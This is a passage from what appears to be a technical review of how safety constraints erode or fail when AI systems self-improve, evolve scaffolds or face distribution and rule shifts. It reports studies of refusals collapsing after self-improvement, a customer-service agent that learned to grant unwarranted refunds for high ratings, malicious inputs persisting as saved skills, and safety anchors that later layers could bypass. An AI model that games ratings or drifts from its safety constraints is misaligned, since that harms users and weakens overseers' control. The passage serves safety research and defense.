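These studies learn policies, risk predictors or priors, so they don't test whether a constraint still holds on new tasks when the outer loop also chooses the architecture. Moeini and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from experiments that varied the size of the network and the length of the history it receives. Size had little effect on SCARED but a large effect on a method that imitates recorded learning runs. A longer history helped SCARED and hurt the imitation method. A search run with one training method could therefore choose a design that works poorly with another.

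Part of Ni and Kamgarpour's method could apply directly to architecture search. Its test phase only draws a policy, runs it and measures the return and cost, so the policies could come from networks with different architectures, or even be scaffolds. A search could train and freeze one design for each training task, then add one that is safe on all of them. The episodes would have to be independent, which excludes agents that keep memories from one episode to the next. The method would also need a measure of distance between tasks, which is simple to define for noise levels in a grid but much harder for two software projects.

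The guarantee doesn't cover the usual arrangement in architecture search, where the inner loop trains the chosen architecture on the new task. Each training step creates a policy with no recorded cost. Xu and Zhu's safe updates might help, but they need a safe starting policy. An architecture with untrained weights doesn't provide one, so the outer loop would have to supply safe weights along with the architecture.

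Tests of such a system should count held-out tasks rather than runs, because many runs on one task give little evidence about the next. The 299 clean trials needed to support a 1% limit on the failure rate must therefore each use a different held-out task. Each trial has to include the whole adaptation process, and it may take hundreds of episodes to determine whether a policy met its constraint on one task.

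## Whether safety erodes over many generations

Safety can decline even when the tasks and test conditions stay the same, if a search keeps selecting for performance and nothing in the score depends on safety. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) call this safety-property erosion, in which successive updates weaken a constraint that used to hold, even as task performance improves.

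### How selection wears a property away

Suppose nearly every scaffold in a population checks for permission before it deletes a file, but unauthorised deletions don't affect the fitness score. Mutation will break the check in some offspring. The search doesn't select against them, so they reproduce too, and the share of scaffolds with a working check falls. It falls faster if the check lowers performance, for example by using up time.

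Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out the effect of selection alone for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Their proof implies that

change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where s is the safety of each possible behaviour and w is the weight that training gives it for its performance. The same formula describes one round of selection among candidates. If safer candidates tend to perform worse, the covariance is negative and average safety falls. If safety and performance are unrelated, selection leaves average safety unchanged, although mutation can still lower it.

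If a safety check slightly lowers performance, selection can take many generations to noticeably reduce how many scaffolds have it. Suppose 99% of scaffolds have the check and solve 50% of their tasks, the rest solve 51%, and the search draws parents in proportion to tasks solved. Without mutation, the share with the check falls to 65% after 200 generations and 21% after 300, but a team that watched only the first 50 would see it fall just to 97%.

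*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) says that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". That holds only when the covariance between safety and performance is negative. In SEVerA, by contrast, the ban on altering programs went along with better performance.

### The 1% estimate

Lin and colleagues also calculate that if safety compliance falls by 1% per generation, the cumulative reduction is 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, but they did not measure the 1% rate.

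The estimate assumes that every generation loses the same fraction of the remaining safety, that offspring inherit every loss, and that nothing restores what was lost. It describes the scaffold population above if 1% of offspring lose the check each generation and the check does not affect fitness. The result is sensitive to the loss rate. After 50 generations, the loss is 22% at a rate of 0.5% and 64% at 2%. The result is just as sensitive to recovery. If mutation also restored the check in 3% of the scaffolds that lacked it each generation, the share with a check would never fall below 75%.

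The assumption that unsafe changes can persist when nobody removes them has some support. Lin and colleagues fed 40 malicious inputs to Hermes, an agent that turns its experience into reusable skills without human approval. All 40 ended up in saved skills, and Hermes has no way to expire old skills. A second agent, OpenClaw, which needs a user's consent to save a skill, saved none. The experiment didn't measure how often a search produces unsafe changes.

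Even a weak safety test limits erosion if the search applies it in every generation. If 1% of offspring lose the safety check each generation, a test that catches a random 80% of the scaffolds lacking it would hold their share at about 0.25%. That figure assumes the test's misses are random. If the test can never detect a fifth of the ways the check breaks, those faults build up at 0.2% per generation and affect nearly 10% of scaffolds after 50 generations.

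Safety tests also have to compare each new version with a fixed limit or with the first approved version. A drop of one percentage point per generation is too small to detect in 300 test runs, but the total drop after 50 generations would be obvious. If a rule only requires each new version to be no worse than the current one, like the rule for insulin doses in the Seldonian example, small losses can accumulate when the "current" version is replaced every generation.

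### Measured declines

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They compared several systems before and after self-improvement. Absolute-Zero trains a model on coding tasks it writes for itself. SE-Agent keeps the same weights but stores lessons from earlier work in its memory. AFlow searches over scaffolds, so it is the closest of the three to architecture search. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code.

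| System | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero, four models | Weights | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
| Absolute-Zero, two coding models | Weights | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| SE-Agent, three rounds | Memory | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| AFlow, 20 iterations | Scaffold | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% |

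The two coding models lost six or seven points on HarmBench but nearly all their refusals on RedCode-Gen, so a single rate of erosion per generation can't describe even one system.

Before-and-after figures also don't show whether a decline was gradual or sudden. Gong and colleagues point out that identifying cumulative harm requires measuring intermediate states. Shao and colleagues report two series of such measurements. When they ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested it every ten steps, safety declined gradually. In a simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory, safety stayed level and then collapsed around round 60. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun giving refunds to get high ratings. That series used only ten test queries at a time, so its details are uncertain, but the pattern is very different from a steady 1% loss.

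AFlow's drop in refusals may not have been gradual either. The search began with a single model call and ended with a scaffold that generates three answers and picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to favour more detailed answers, including more complete malicious code. If each call refuses 36.3% of the time and the scaffold refuses only when all three calls do, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. This calculation assumes the three answers are independent, which is unlikely, so the match may be partly luck. Still, one ordinary-looking structural change could account for most of the drop. The same search raised accuracy on coding problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, so selection by accuracy would keep that change.

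The study also tested agents that build their own tools, and 65.5% of those trials ended unsafely. This is evidence of risk, but without an earlier measurement for comparison, it doesn't show whether safety eroded.

Shao and colleagues found only harmless coding tasks in Absolute-Zero's training data, so harmful data did not cause its decline in safety. Reinforcement learning lowered one coding model's HarmBench score from 70.5% to 63.5%. When they instead trained that model to imitate its own correct solutions, its score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%.

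Cho and colleagues found that a decline in safety is avoidable. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 points, whereas it rose by about 25 points in models that learned by imitating worked solutions. The reinforcement learning results varied by model, however. On the largest test set, a maths model that began with 62.6% harmful answers improved, while a 32-billion-parameter model with prior instruction training, which started out safer and so had more room to get worse, went from 9.9% to 15.7%.

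Later repairs helped only partly. Shao and colleagues retrained an Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 safety examples, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the last step of AFlow's scaffold raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

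### Anchoring the features that drive refusal

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tried to prevent the loss of safety during training. What they call evolution is a series of gradient updates to the weights of one network. The architecture stays fixed, and there is no population or selection among candidates.

In one experiment, three small language models trained on self-generated tasks for 500 steps, using Absolute-Zero and a second method, EVOL-RL. With no safety measure, the share of 520 harmful requests they refused fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. Under EVOL-RL, it fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B, and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B.

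Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, and a longer run showed that the constant compounding estimate was far too pessimistic here. Gemma-2-2B kept 76.4% of its refusals over 500 steps. If it had kept losing the same proportion every 500 steps, it would have refused about 7% of harmful requests after 5,000 steps, but it refused 61.2%. The model was still hardly safe, since it failed to refuse nearly two in five harmful requests.

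#### The two objectives

The first remedy adds a reward for safe outputs:

maximise E(θ) + λ_R · average of R(x, y).

E is the original training objective, θ the weights, and R the score that a separate reward model gives to output y for prompt x. Adding this reward effectively penalises unsafe outputs.

The second remedy, circuit-anchored evolution, penalises changes inside the network:

maximise E(θ) − λ · A(θ), where A(θ) = average over x of Σ D(f_k(x; θ₀), f_k(x; θ)).

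The sum covers a fixed set of internal features called the safety circuit. Here f_k is the activation of feature k, θ₀ is the set of weights before training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An activation is a single number rather than a distribution, so D can't be applied to it directly. The simpler of the paper's two versions replaces D with the squared change in the activation divided by 2σ², where σ is a fixed scale.

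Liu and colleagues find the features in three steps:

1. Take a transcoder, a separately trained model that rewrites the activity of a network's layer as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one prompt.
2. Score each feature by multiplying its activation by its influence on the probability of a refusal.
3. Keep the features that score highly on each of three sets of harmful prompts, 1,429 prompts in all.

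Between 1.2% and 1.8% of features remained. Setting them to zero in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The chosen features clearly affect refusals but don't account for all of them.

#### Results and over-refusal

With the anchor, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved at their tasks about as much as without it. In the 5,000-step run, the model with the anchor still refused 95.8% and had a task score of 45.4, compared with 45.8 without it. Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, refused 98.5% after 500 steps with the anchor and 69.9% without. The reward model slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it, and it reduced the gains in task performance.

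This comparison probably makes the anchor look better than it is. Liu and colleagues don't report the weight λ_R, and a badly chosen penalty weight can make a sound method look poor. They also didn't compare the anchor with a simpler penalty on changes to the model's outputs, similar to the one Cho and colleagues used.

A larger λ also has drawbacks. In tests on the Llama model, refusals of harmful requests reached about 90% at λ = 0.5. At higher values, the model refused many more harmless requests (over-refusal) and performed slightly worse on its tasks. The paper gives conflicting values for λ in the main experiments, 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The second seems more likely, at least for Llama, since even 0.5 was not enough to reach 95%.

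At λ = 0.8, over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses, was below 18%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the anchored Llama model would refuse about 23 more of those 100 than the unprotected one, but it might also refuse up to 1,780 harmless requests. Users would notice these refusals, but the task score doesn't include them, so the paper's claim of "minimal capability loss" leaves them out.

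### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the anchor loss A(θ) is at most ε after training, the average probability of refusing harmful prompts has changed by at most C√ε. The constant C depends on the number of anchored features, their largest possible activation, and how strongly refusals respond to them. If C were 2, keeping the change within five percentage points would require an anchor loss of at most 0.000625. The paper reports neither C nor the anchor loss for any of its models, so the theorem doesn't explain the 95% figure. Raising λ makes a small loss more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

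The proof also relies on an approximation. It treats the probability of refusal as a function of the anchored features alone, and as the same function before and after training. The Llama experiment contradicts the first part, since half of the refusals didn't need those features. The second part fails if training changes the later layers, which turn features into words. Those layers could stop responding to the features, in which case refusals would disappear while the anchor loss stayed at zero. A safer statement is

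change in refusal probability ≤ C√ε + r,

where r is the change that comes from everything outside the anchored features. The measured refusal rates suggest that r was small in these runs, but nothing in the objective limits it.

#### Other inputs

The theorem's conclusion is about harmful prompts, but the training procedure measures the anchor loss on 64 reference prompts at a time, and the paper doesn't specify what those prompts are. The anchor loss is an average, so it can hide a large change in a small group of prompts. If one kind of prompt makes up a share q of the reference prompts, its own loss can be as high as ε/q, so its bound is C√(ε/q). This bound is ten times looser for a kind that makes up 1% of the reference prompts, and there is no bound for a kind that is missing from them.

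The experiments provide some evidence beyond the theorem, because Liu and colleagues did not use the 520 test requests to find the features. But these are direct requests for harmful content, and the study did not test whether an anchored agent avoids harmful actions when it uses tools.

#### Searches that replace the features

The anchored features may not be the only ones that can produce refusals. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3-8B for small groups of neurons that could produce refusals on their own. Separate searches of the same model found groups that overlapped by only 26% on average. During safety training, the overlap between groups from successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. Safety training is meant to change refusals, so it may disturb these groups more than training on maths does. Even so, the results count against Liu and colleagues' assumption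 that one circuit, identified before training, will remain the right one to protect.

Changing the architecture raises a more basic problem, because each anchored feature belongs to a particular layer and is detected by a transcoder trained on that layer. If the search removes the layer or changes its width, f_k(x; θ) and the anchor loss are no longer defined. If the search replaces the layer with one of the same size, the old transcoder still produces numbers, but they may no longer measure the same feature. Training a new transcoder would produce new features, which someone would have to match to the old ones. Network morphisms, which initially leave the network's outputs unchanged, would avoid the problem only in layers that the search does not change.

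In scaffold search, the anchor would remain well defined but give no protection. The model's weights stay fixed, so its features respond to any prompt as before and the anchor loss is always zero. AFlow's search also left the weights unchanged, yet most refusals disappeared. A search that changes layers or scaffolds therefore needs a constraint on the whole system's behavior, such as a minimum refusal rate on harmful requests and a maximum on harmless ones. Both rates mean the same thing for every design, and feasibility rules can enforce the limits in each generation.

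## Whether constraints hold under conditions the search did not test

A constraint can fail without any change to the design if conditions change after testing. The inputs or environment may change, as when a network tested on clear days has to drive in fog. The search may also produce a kind of candidate that was missing from a learned safety predictor's training data. The safety rule itself may change too, as when a company decides that deleting a file needs a manager's approval as well as the user's. More test runs under the old conditions don't protect against fog or the new approval rule. A proof for all inputs does protect against fog, but it doesn't cover the new rule.

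### A bound for new inputs and environments

For a fixed candidate and a fixed rule,

violation rate in use ≤ violation rate in testing + d,

where d is the total variation distance between the conditions of testing and those of use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any single event:

d = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

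The bound follows because "the candidate breaks the rule" is one of those events, so its probability can't change by more than d.

If the violation rate is 1% in testing and the distance d between test conditions and conditions in use is 0.05, the rate in use can be as high as 6%. It reaches 6% if new cases replace 5% of the test cases, all safe, and the candidate fails in every new case. Even a candidate that never breaks the rule in testing could reach 5%. The bound can't support a 1% limit unless d is below 0.01. If d is 0.005, the rate in testing must be at most 0.5%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 598 trials without a violation, compared with 299 to show a rate of at most 1%.

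Small differences also add up over a long run. If the environment's response differs from the tests by a distance of up to 0.001 at each step, the distance over 50 steps can be almost 0.05.

Knowing what has changed can give a much tighter bound. Suppose a driving network had a violation rate of 1% in tests split equally between day and night, but 80% of its use is by day. The distance between test and use conditions is 0.3, so the general bound allows a violation rate of 31%. But if day driving and night driving are each the same as in the tests, no kind of case is more than 1.6 times as common in use, and the violation rate can't exceed 1.6%.

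### Why the distance is hard to know

Before a design goes into use, nobody has a sample of the conditions it will meet. Even a large sample of continuous data, such as sensor readings, would not give a useful upper limit on d without assumptions about the two distributions. Hore and Barber (2026) proved in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that, without such assumptions, any valid 95% upper limit on d must equal 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical and the samples are enormous. Two samples of continuous readings almost never share a value, so the data can't exclude the possibility that the distributions have no values in common.

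Showing that two sets of conditions differ is easier than showing that they are similar. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) describes training a classifier to tell samples from the two apart. If the samples are equally common and the classifier's error rate is e, then the total variation distance d is at least 1 − 2e. An error rate of 40% would put d at 0.2 or more. A distance that large makes the safety bound nearly useless, though it doesn't show that the candidate is unsafe. An error rate of 50% is inconclusive, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

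Hore and Barber's solution is to add the same random noise to both samples and measure the distance between the results. This "blurred" distance has usable upper limits, but it is never larger than the real distance. Adding it to the violation rate from testing could therefore understate the risk, unless small changes to an input do not affect whether the candidate breaks the rule.

Another option is to compare only the costs a robot incurs, instead of everything about its environment. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) measures the distance between the simulated and real cost distributions, and widens its safety bounds to allow for a stated amount of shift. On a simulated running robot, the adjusted guarantee held but was too pessimistic when the starting positions varied less than in the original simulation. The approach is partly circular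 for violations that either happen or don't, because the distance is then the increase in the violation rate, which is what the user wanted to know.

### Designs chosen under one distribution and used under another

The evidence from architecture search concerns accuracy rather than safety violations, but it shows how much the ranking of designs can change when the test data change. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 vision transformers (attention-based image classifiers) on ordinary photographs and on eight shifted datasets, including blurred images, sketches and pictures made by an image generator. The designs took their weights from three shared networks.

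Designs with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, within 1.39 percentage points on average, differed by an average of 3.80 points on the shifted images and by up to 11.85 points on one kind. The differences grew as the corruption became more severe. When the researchers divided designs into 30 groups by size, the design in each group that was most accurate on ordinary photographs was generally not the best choice for the shifted images. A search that selects on ordinary images can therefore discard designs that would handle a shift better, and its scores would not show the loss.

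Ho and colleagues also tested shortcuts that rank designs without training them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Ranking designs by parameter count did better than the seven more elaborate methods. Its average τ was 0.46 on ordinary images and 0.36 on shifted ones, which means it ordered about 73% and 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

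Real data also change over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks on all the data up to a given period and tested them on earlier and later periods. Their datasets were school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Networks with the highest accuracy in the training period tended to lose accuracy fastest afterwards, probably because they relied on details that soon changed. Pretrained networks with frozen weights were less accurate at first but declined more slowly. A network that declines faster can still be more accurate, as when one falls from 95% to 85% and another from 80% to 77%. But a fast decline is a problem for a safety limit because it shortens the time before the network exceeds the limit.

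The best design can also depend on what is wrong with the training data. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) reports searches for a small network that sets the weight of each training example. The later stages of the search mostly explored networks with three or more hidden layers for one kind of labelling error, and networks with one hidden layer for another. The best network for the second kind had two.

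Anyone with dated records can test during a search whether constraints hold as the data change, by training candidates on older data and measuring violations on the newest. The final test then requires even newer data. This method only tests shifts that have already happened, but a candidate that fails under a recent shift is a poor choice for future use.

### Worst-case objectives and safety margins

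Instead of testing under one set of conditions, a search can list several and require a candidate to meet the limit in all of them:

maximise f(a), subject to v(a, P) ≤ c for every P in U.

Here v(a, P) is the violation rate of design a under conditions P, and U is the list of conditions. If no design meets the limit under every condition in U, the search can instead minimise the highest violation rate across them.

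Suppose design J has a violation rate of 0.2% in clear weather and 5% in fog, while design K has 0.8% in both. If 5% of driving is in fog, J averages 0.44% and K 0.8%, so a search that uses the average picks J. If the share of fog rises to 20%, J's average rises to 1.16% and breaks a 1% limit, while K's stays at 0.8%. A search that uses the worst-case rate picks K from the start, but K causes nearly twice as many violations as J if the share of fog stays at 5%.

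The conditions on the list can be generated automatically instead of written by hand. In *NAS-OoD* (Bai, 2021), a generator learns to create images on which the candidate networks do badly, while the search looks for an architecture that does well on them. Bai reports better accuracy on shifted images than earlier methods, with far fewer parameters. But the generator covers only the kinds of shift it can produce, so the architecture may fail under others, just as networks evolved to resist one attack often failed under another.

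Testing under more conditions also takes longer. Showing that a candidate is within a 1% limit under each of 20 conditions takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 trials without a violation. The allowed error doesn't need to be divided among the conditions, because the candidate has to pass every one. But a very long list of conditions may exclude every useful design. For example, if the list includes a floor too slippery to walk on, a robot may be able to meet the limit only by never moving.

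*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) illustrates how weak a guarantee can become when it has to cover a shift between training and test conditions. The robot learned to avoid obstacles that tended to be smaller than those in the test. With 5,000 training environments, the method guaranteed an expected success rate of at least 80.3%. That is useful for a robot that can safely bump into things, but it falls far short of limiting failures to 1%.

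### Noticing a shift during use

Nobody can list every condition in advance, so it also helps to monitor the design in use. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) presents a way to do this without estimating the distance between distributions. The method compares a robot's average cost in new environments with the bound established in training, and reports a harmful shift if the cost is higher than chance can explain. It allows for chance using Hoeffding's inequality, which is again very conservative for rare violations.

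For a candidate with a guaranteed violation rate of 1%, the method would need 14 violations in 100 runs to report a shift at 95% confidence. The exact binomial calculation would need only 4. If the true rate had risen to 6%, the exact calculation would detect the change within 100 runs about 86% of the time. Those runs would include about six violations on average, so this kind of monitoring suits harms that people can repair.

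A warning before the violation would be better. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a system that records the states in which a robot made errors and raises an alarm when the robot comes close to one of those states. The user chooses what share of future errors the alarm may miss. In one simulation, a drone crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. If the user lets the alarm miss 20% of crashes, up to 10.4% of all flights could still end in a crash without warning.

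The total variation bound applies here too, but only to the states in which errors happen. A change in the wallpaper would not affect the miss rate if the drone kept crashing in the same places. If a shift moved the crashes to new places, the miss rate could rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of crash states. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much a shift could increase the number of crashes.

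### Safety predictors on unfamiliar designs

Some searches use a learned predictor to avoid testing every candidate. The predictor is trained on designs, so it faces a distribution shift whenever the search produces a new kind of design, even if the inputs and the environment stay the same. According to *CARL* (2025), research on these predictors has neglected this shift. CARL separates the features of a design that affect performance from those that only correlate with it, which improved predictions in five search spaces.

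*GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) introduced FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for predicting whether a scaffold will solve a given task. The predictor receives the task and a graph of the scaffold's model calls with their prompts. The scaffolds came from two search systems, AFlow and G-Designer. Predictors averaged 78% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same system and the same kind of task. When they were trained on scaffolds from one system and tested on scaffolds from the other, accuracy was between 48% and 68%.

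Even the 78% is weak evidence about unfamiliar designs, because the benchmark splits pairs of scaffolds and tasks at random and has only 30 to 42 AFlow scaffolds for each kind of task. Nearly every AFlow scaffold in the test data must therefore also appear in the training data, paired with other tasks.

A newer predictor has much the same weakness. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) adds the scaffold's full code and prompts to the predictor's input. The predictor was 80% accurate on familiar scaffolds, but 62% accurate when it trained on AFlow's scaffolds and predicted the performance of G-Designer's. The best older predictor got 60% on the same test.

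All these figures are for success at tasks. Predicting safety may be harder, since violations are rarer and give a predictor fewer examples to learn from. Suppose 10% of new designs are unsafe and a predictor classifies both safe and unsafe designs with 80% accuracy. Then 2.7% of the designs it approves are unsafe. At 60% accuracy, the share is 6.9%, not much better than the 10% without a predictor. Selecting for high predicted safety makes this worse, because it favours designs whose safety the predictor overestimates.

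Predictors can still save a lot of computation. In the FLORA-Bench study, using one to guide AFlow made the search about 125 times faster and lowered the success rate of its scaffolds by 0.1 on average, while using random scores instead lowered it by about 0.2. It is sensible to use a safety predictor to decide which candidates to test first, but the final choice needs real trials. The search should also test some candidates from every generation, whatever the prediction, and retrain the predictor on the results.

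Predicting how a fixed network will perform on new inputs is a related problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that one prediction method became less effective as image corruption grew more severe, which is when accurate estimates matter most. Many other methods worked well on some strongly shifted datasets, though, so the size of a shift doesn't fully determine how predictable its effects are.

### When the safety rule changes

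The total variation bound does not cover a new rule. If the rule forbids actions that used to be allowed, the violation rate can go from 0% to 100% even when the inputs stay the same (d = 0).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using a search over small programs that decide whether an action is authorised. In each generation, a fixed language model wrote two new versions of a program, intended to do the same work with fewer resource-intensive permission checks. Separate records showed which actions each program actually took. To count as fully correct, a program had to avoid unauthorised actions and complete all the permitted work.

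Each program started out correct and checked permission for every request, which used 12 units per check. An obvious way to use fewer units was to store the answer and check again only when the permission's version number changed, because looking up that number used only 1 unit. This was safe under the initial rules, and programs that did it could pass every test.

After four generations, the researchers introduced a new authorisation dependency that none of the initial tests contained. In one variant, a permission could depend on another further up a chain, so revoking the upper one cancelled the lower one without changing its version number. In the other, a resource could be reclassified above the level a permission covered, again without changing the permission's version number.

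The study followed 72 search histories, 24 for each of three language models. The new dependency made the current program unsafe in 22 of the 24 histories that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone, while those written by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All 72 original programs also stayed correct because they still checked every request.

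A good record under the old rules did not predict this problem. In a separate experiment with unchanged rules, all 792 program versions selected from GPT-5.6 Sol's branches were fully correct, while the other two models sometimes produced unsafe ones. An optimiser can learn to satisfy the tested rules perfectly while still depending on a detail that a new rule changes.

#### Old scores and new tests

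The researchers then gave every search the new rule and new tests, and compared ways of choosing what to run next. When the search retested its programs and continued to edit the current one, it repaired the unsafe programs within a generation. When it chose programs from an archive using their old scores, all 22 unsafe programs remained in use through generation 10, when the experiment ended. In 123 of the 132 generations in which an unsafe program was running, a newly written version that passed the current tests was available.

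A search chooses from its archive which program to edit and which to run. The table shows the results of making each choice with old scores or with current tests. The independent tests combined events in ways the main tests did not.

| Choice of program to edit | Choice of program to run | Unsafe on main tests, of 72 | Unsafe on independent tests, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
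| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the programs chosen for editing did not affect safety, because the unsafe program kept running. Retesting the programs chosen to run increased the number of test cases by 23%.

A second study used parts of two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, with their own rules for storing and selecting programs. It covered 48 histories, and the new dependency appeared after eight edits. When selection used old scores, the search still selected an unsafe program after 100 edits in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct one. In one history, the unsafe program had an old score of 0.108 but scored zero on the current tests, and the archive already contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

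The researchers then refreshed the stored scores and feedback after 20 edits and let the search continue to 60 edits. This reduced unsafe programs from 22 to 0 on the main tests and from 25 to 3 on the independent tests. The number of fully correct programs on the independent tests rose from 6 to 43. One of the three remaining unsafe programs kept a single version number for several stored decisions. Rechecking one request updated that number, so an outdated decision about another request looked current.

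The result also held for Casbin, a real access-control engine, on request streams built for the study. Using old scores left 12 of 24 histories with an unsafe program, while using current tests left none. The failures on Casbin came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a model's stronger record on one task doesn't show that it will be the safer model on another.

#### What to run when every candidate fails

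Old scores were one way for an unsafe program to stay in use. Another is that many searches keep the current program when no new version passes, even if the current program has failed too. Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same 42 failed programs to repair, under unchanged rules. In 14 cases, 6 with one model and 8 with the other, both proposed repairs failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original made them all safe.

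A fallback also has to pass the current tests. In the 72 histories with the new dependency, the latest program that had passed all the old tests was unsafe in 20 and otherwise faulty in 15. In another experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program invalid, including the original. Pausing was the only safe choice until a repair passed. The repair took one generation in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

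The choice of program to edit still affects how quickly models repair a failure. The three models had six generations to repair the same 42 failures they had produced. When they edited the failed program, 14 remained unsafe, compared with 1 when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models repaired nearly all of the failures from either starting point.

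### Retesting, rollback and pausing

These results suggest a procedure for whenever a rule, or something a rule depends on, changes:

1. Test the running program under the new rule before it takes any more actions.
2. If it fails, switch to a stored program that passes the current tests. The original is a good one to try first.
3. If no stored program passes, pause.
4. Retest the archive and replace the old scores and feedback before the search selects anything from it.
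5. Resume the search, and run a new version only after it passes the current tests.

The search has to record which rules and tests produced each score so that it is clear when to do this. Otherwise, old and new scores look alike.

The search can still be worthwhile with this procedure. In a study of 288 search histories under unchanged rules, testing every version in full, or rolling back to a version that passed, produced correct final programs in every case. Excluding the tests, their service costs were about 43% lower than those of the original programs. When each version handled only one batch of work, the tests cost more than the programs saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost, including tests, was 35–37% lower.

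The studies had favourable conditions, however, because the original programs were correct and the tests were right about the cases they covered. Network architectures would take longer to retest than small programs, especially if a repair meant training new weights. Pausing, like any fallback, works only where stopping is safe.

The procedure's main weakness is that it responds only after a test exposes the failure. Zhang and colleagues introduced the new dependency and its tests at the same time, but in practice people may discover the dependency only after something goes wrong. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a rule change makes 0.5% of them unauthorised, it will take about 50 unauthorised actions a day until someone writes a test that detects them. The three programs that failed only the independent tests would have kept running, because they passed every test the search used.

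Rolling back the program doesn't undo what it has already done. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the source of an unsafe behaviour may leave its effects in whatever the system has since built from it, such as memories, reusable skills or training data. A record of where each came from would let people find and retest those the failed program produced.
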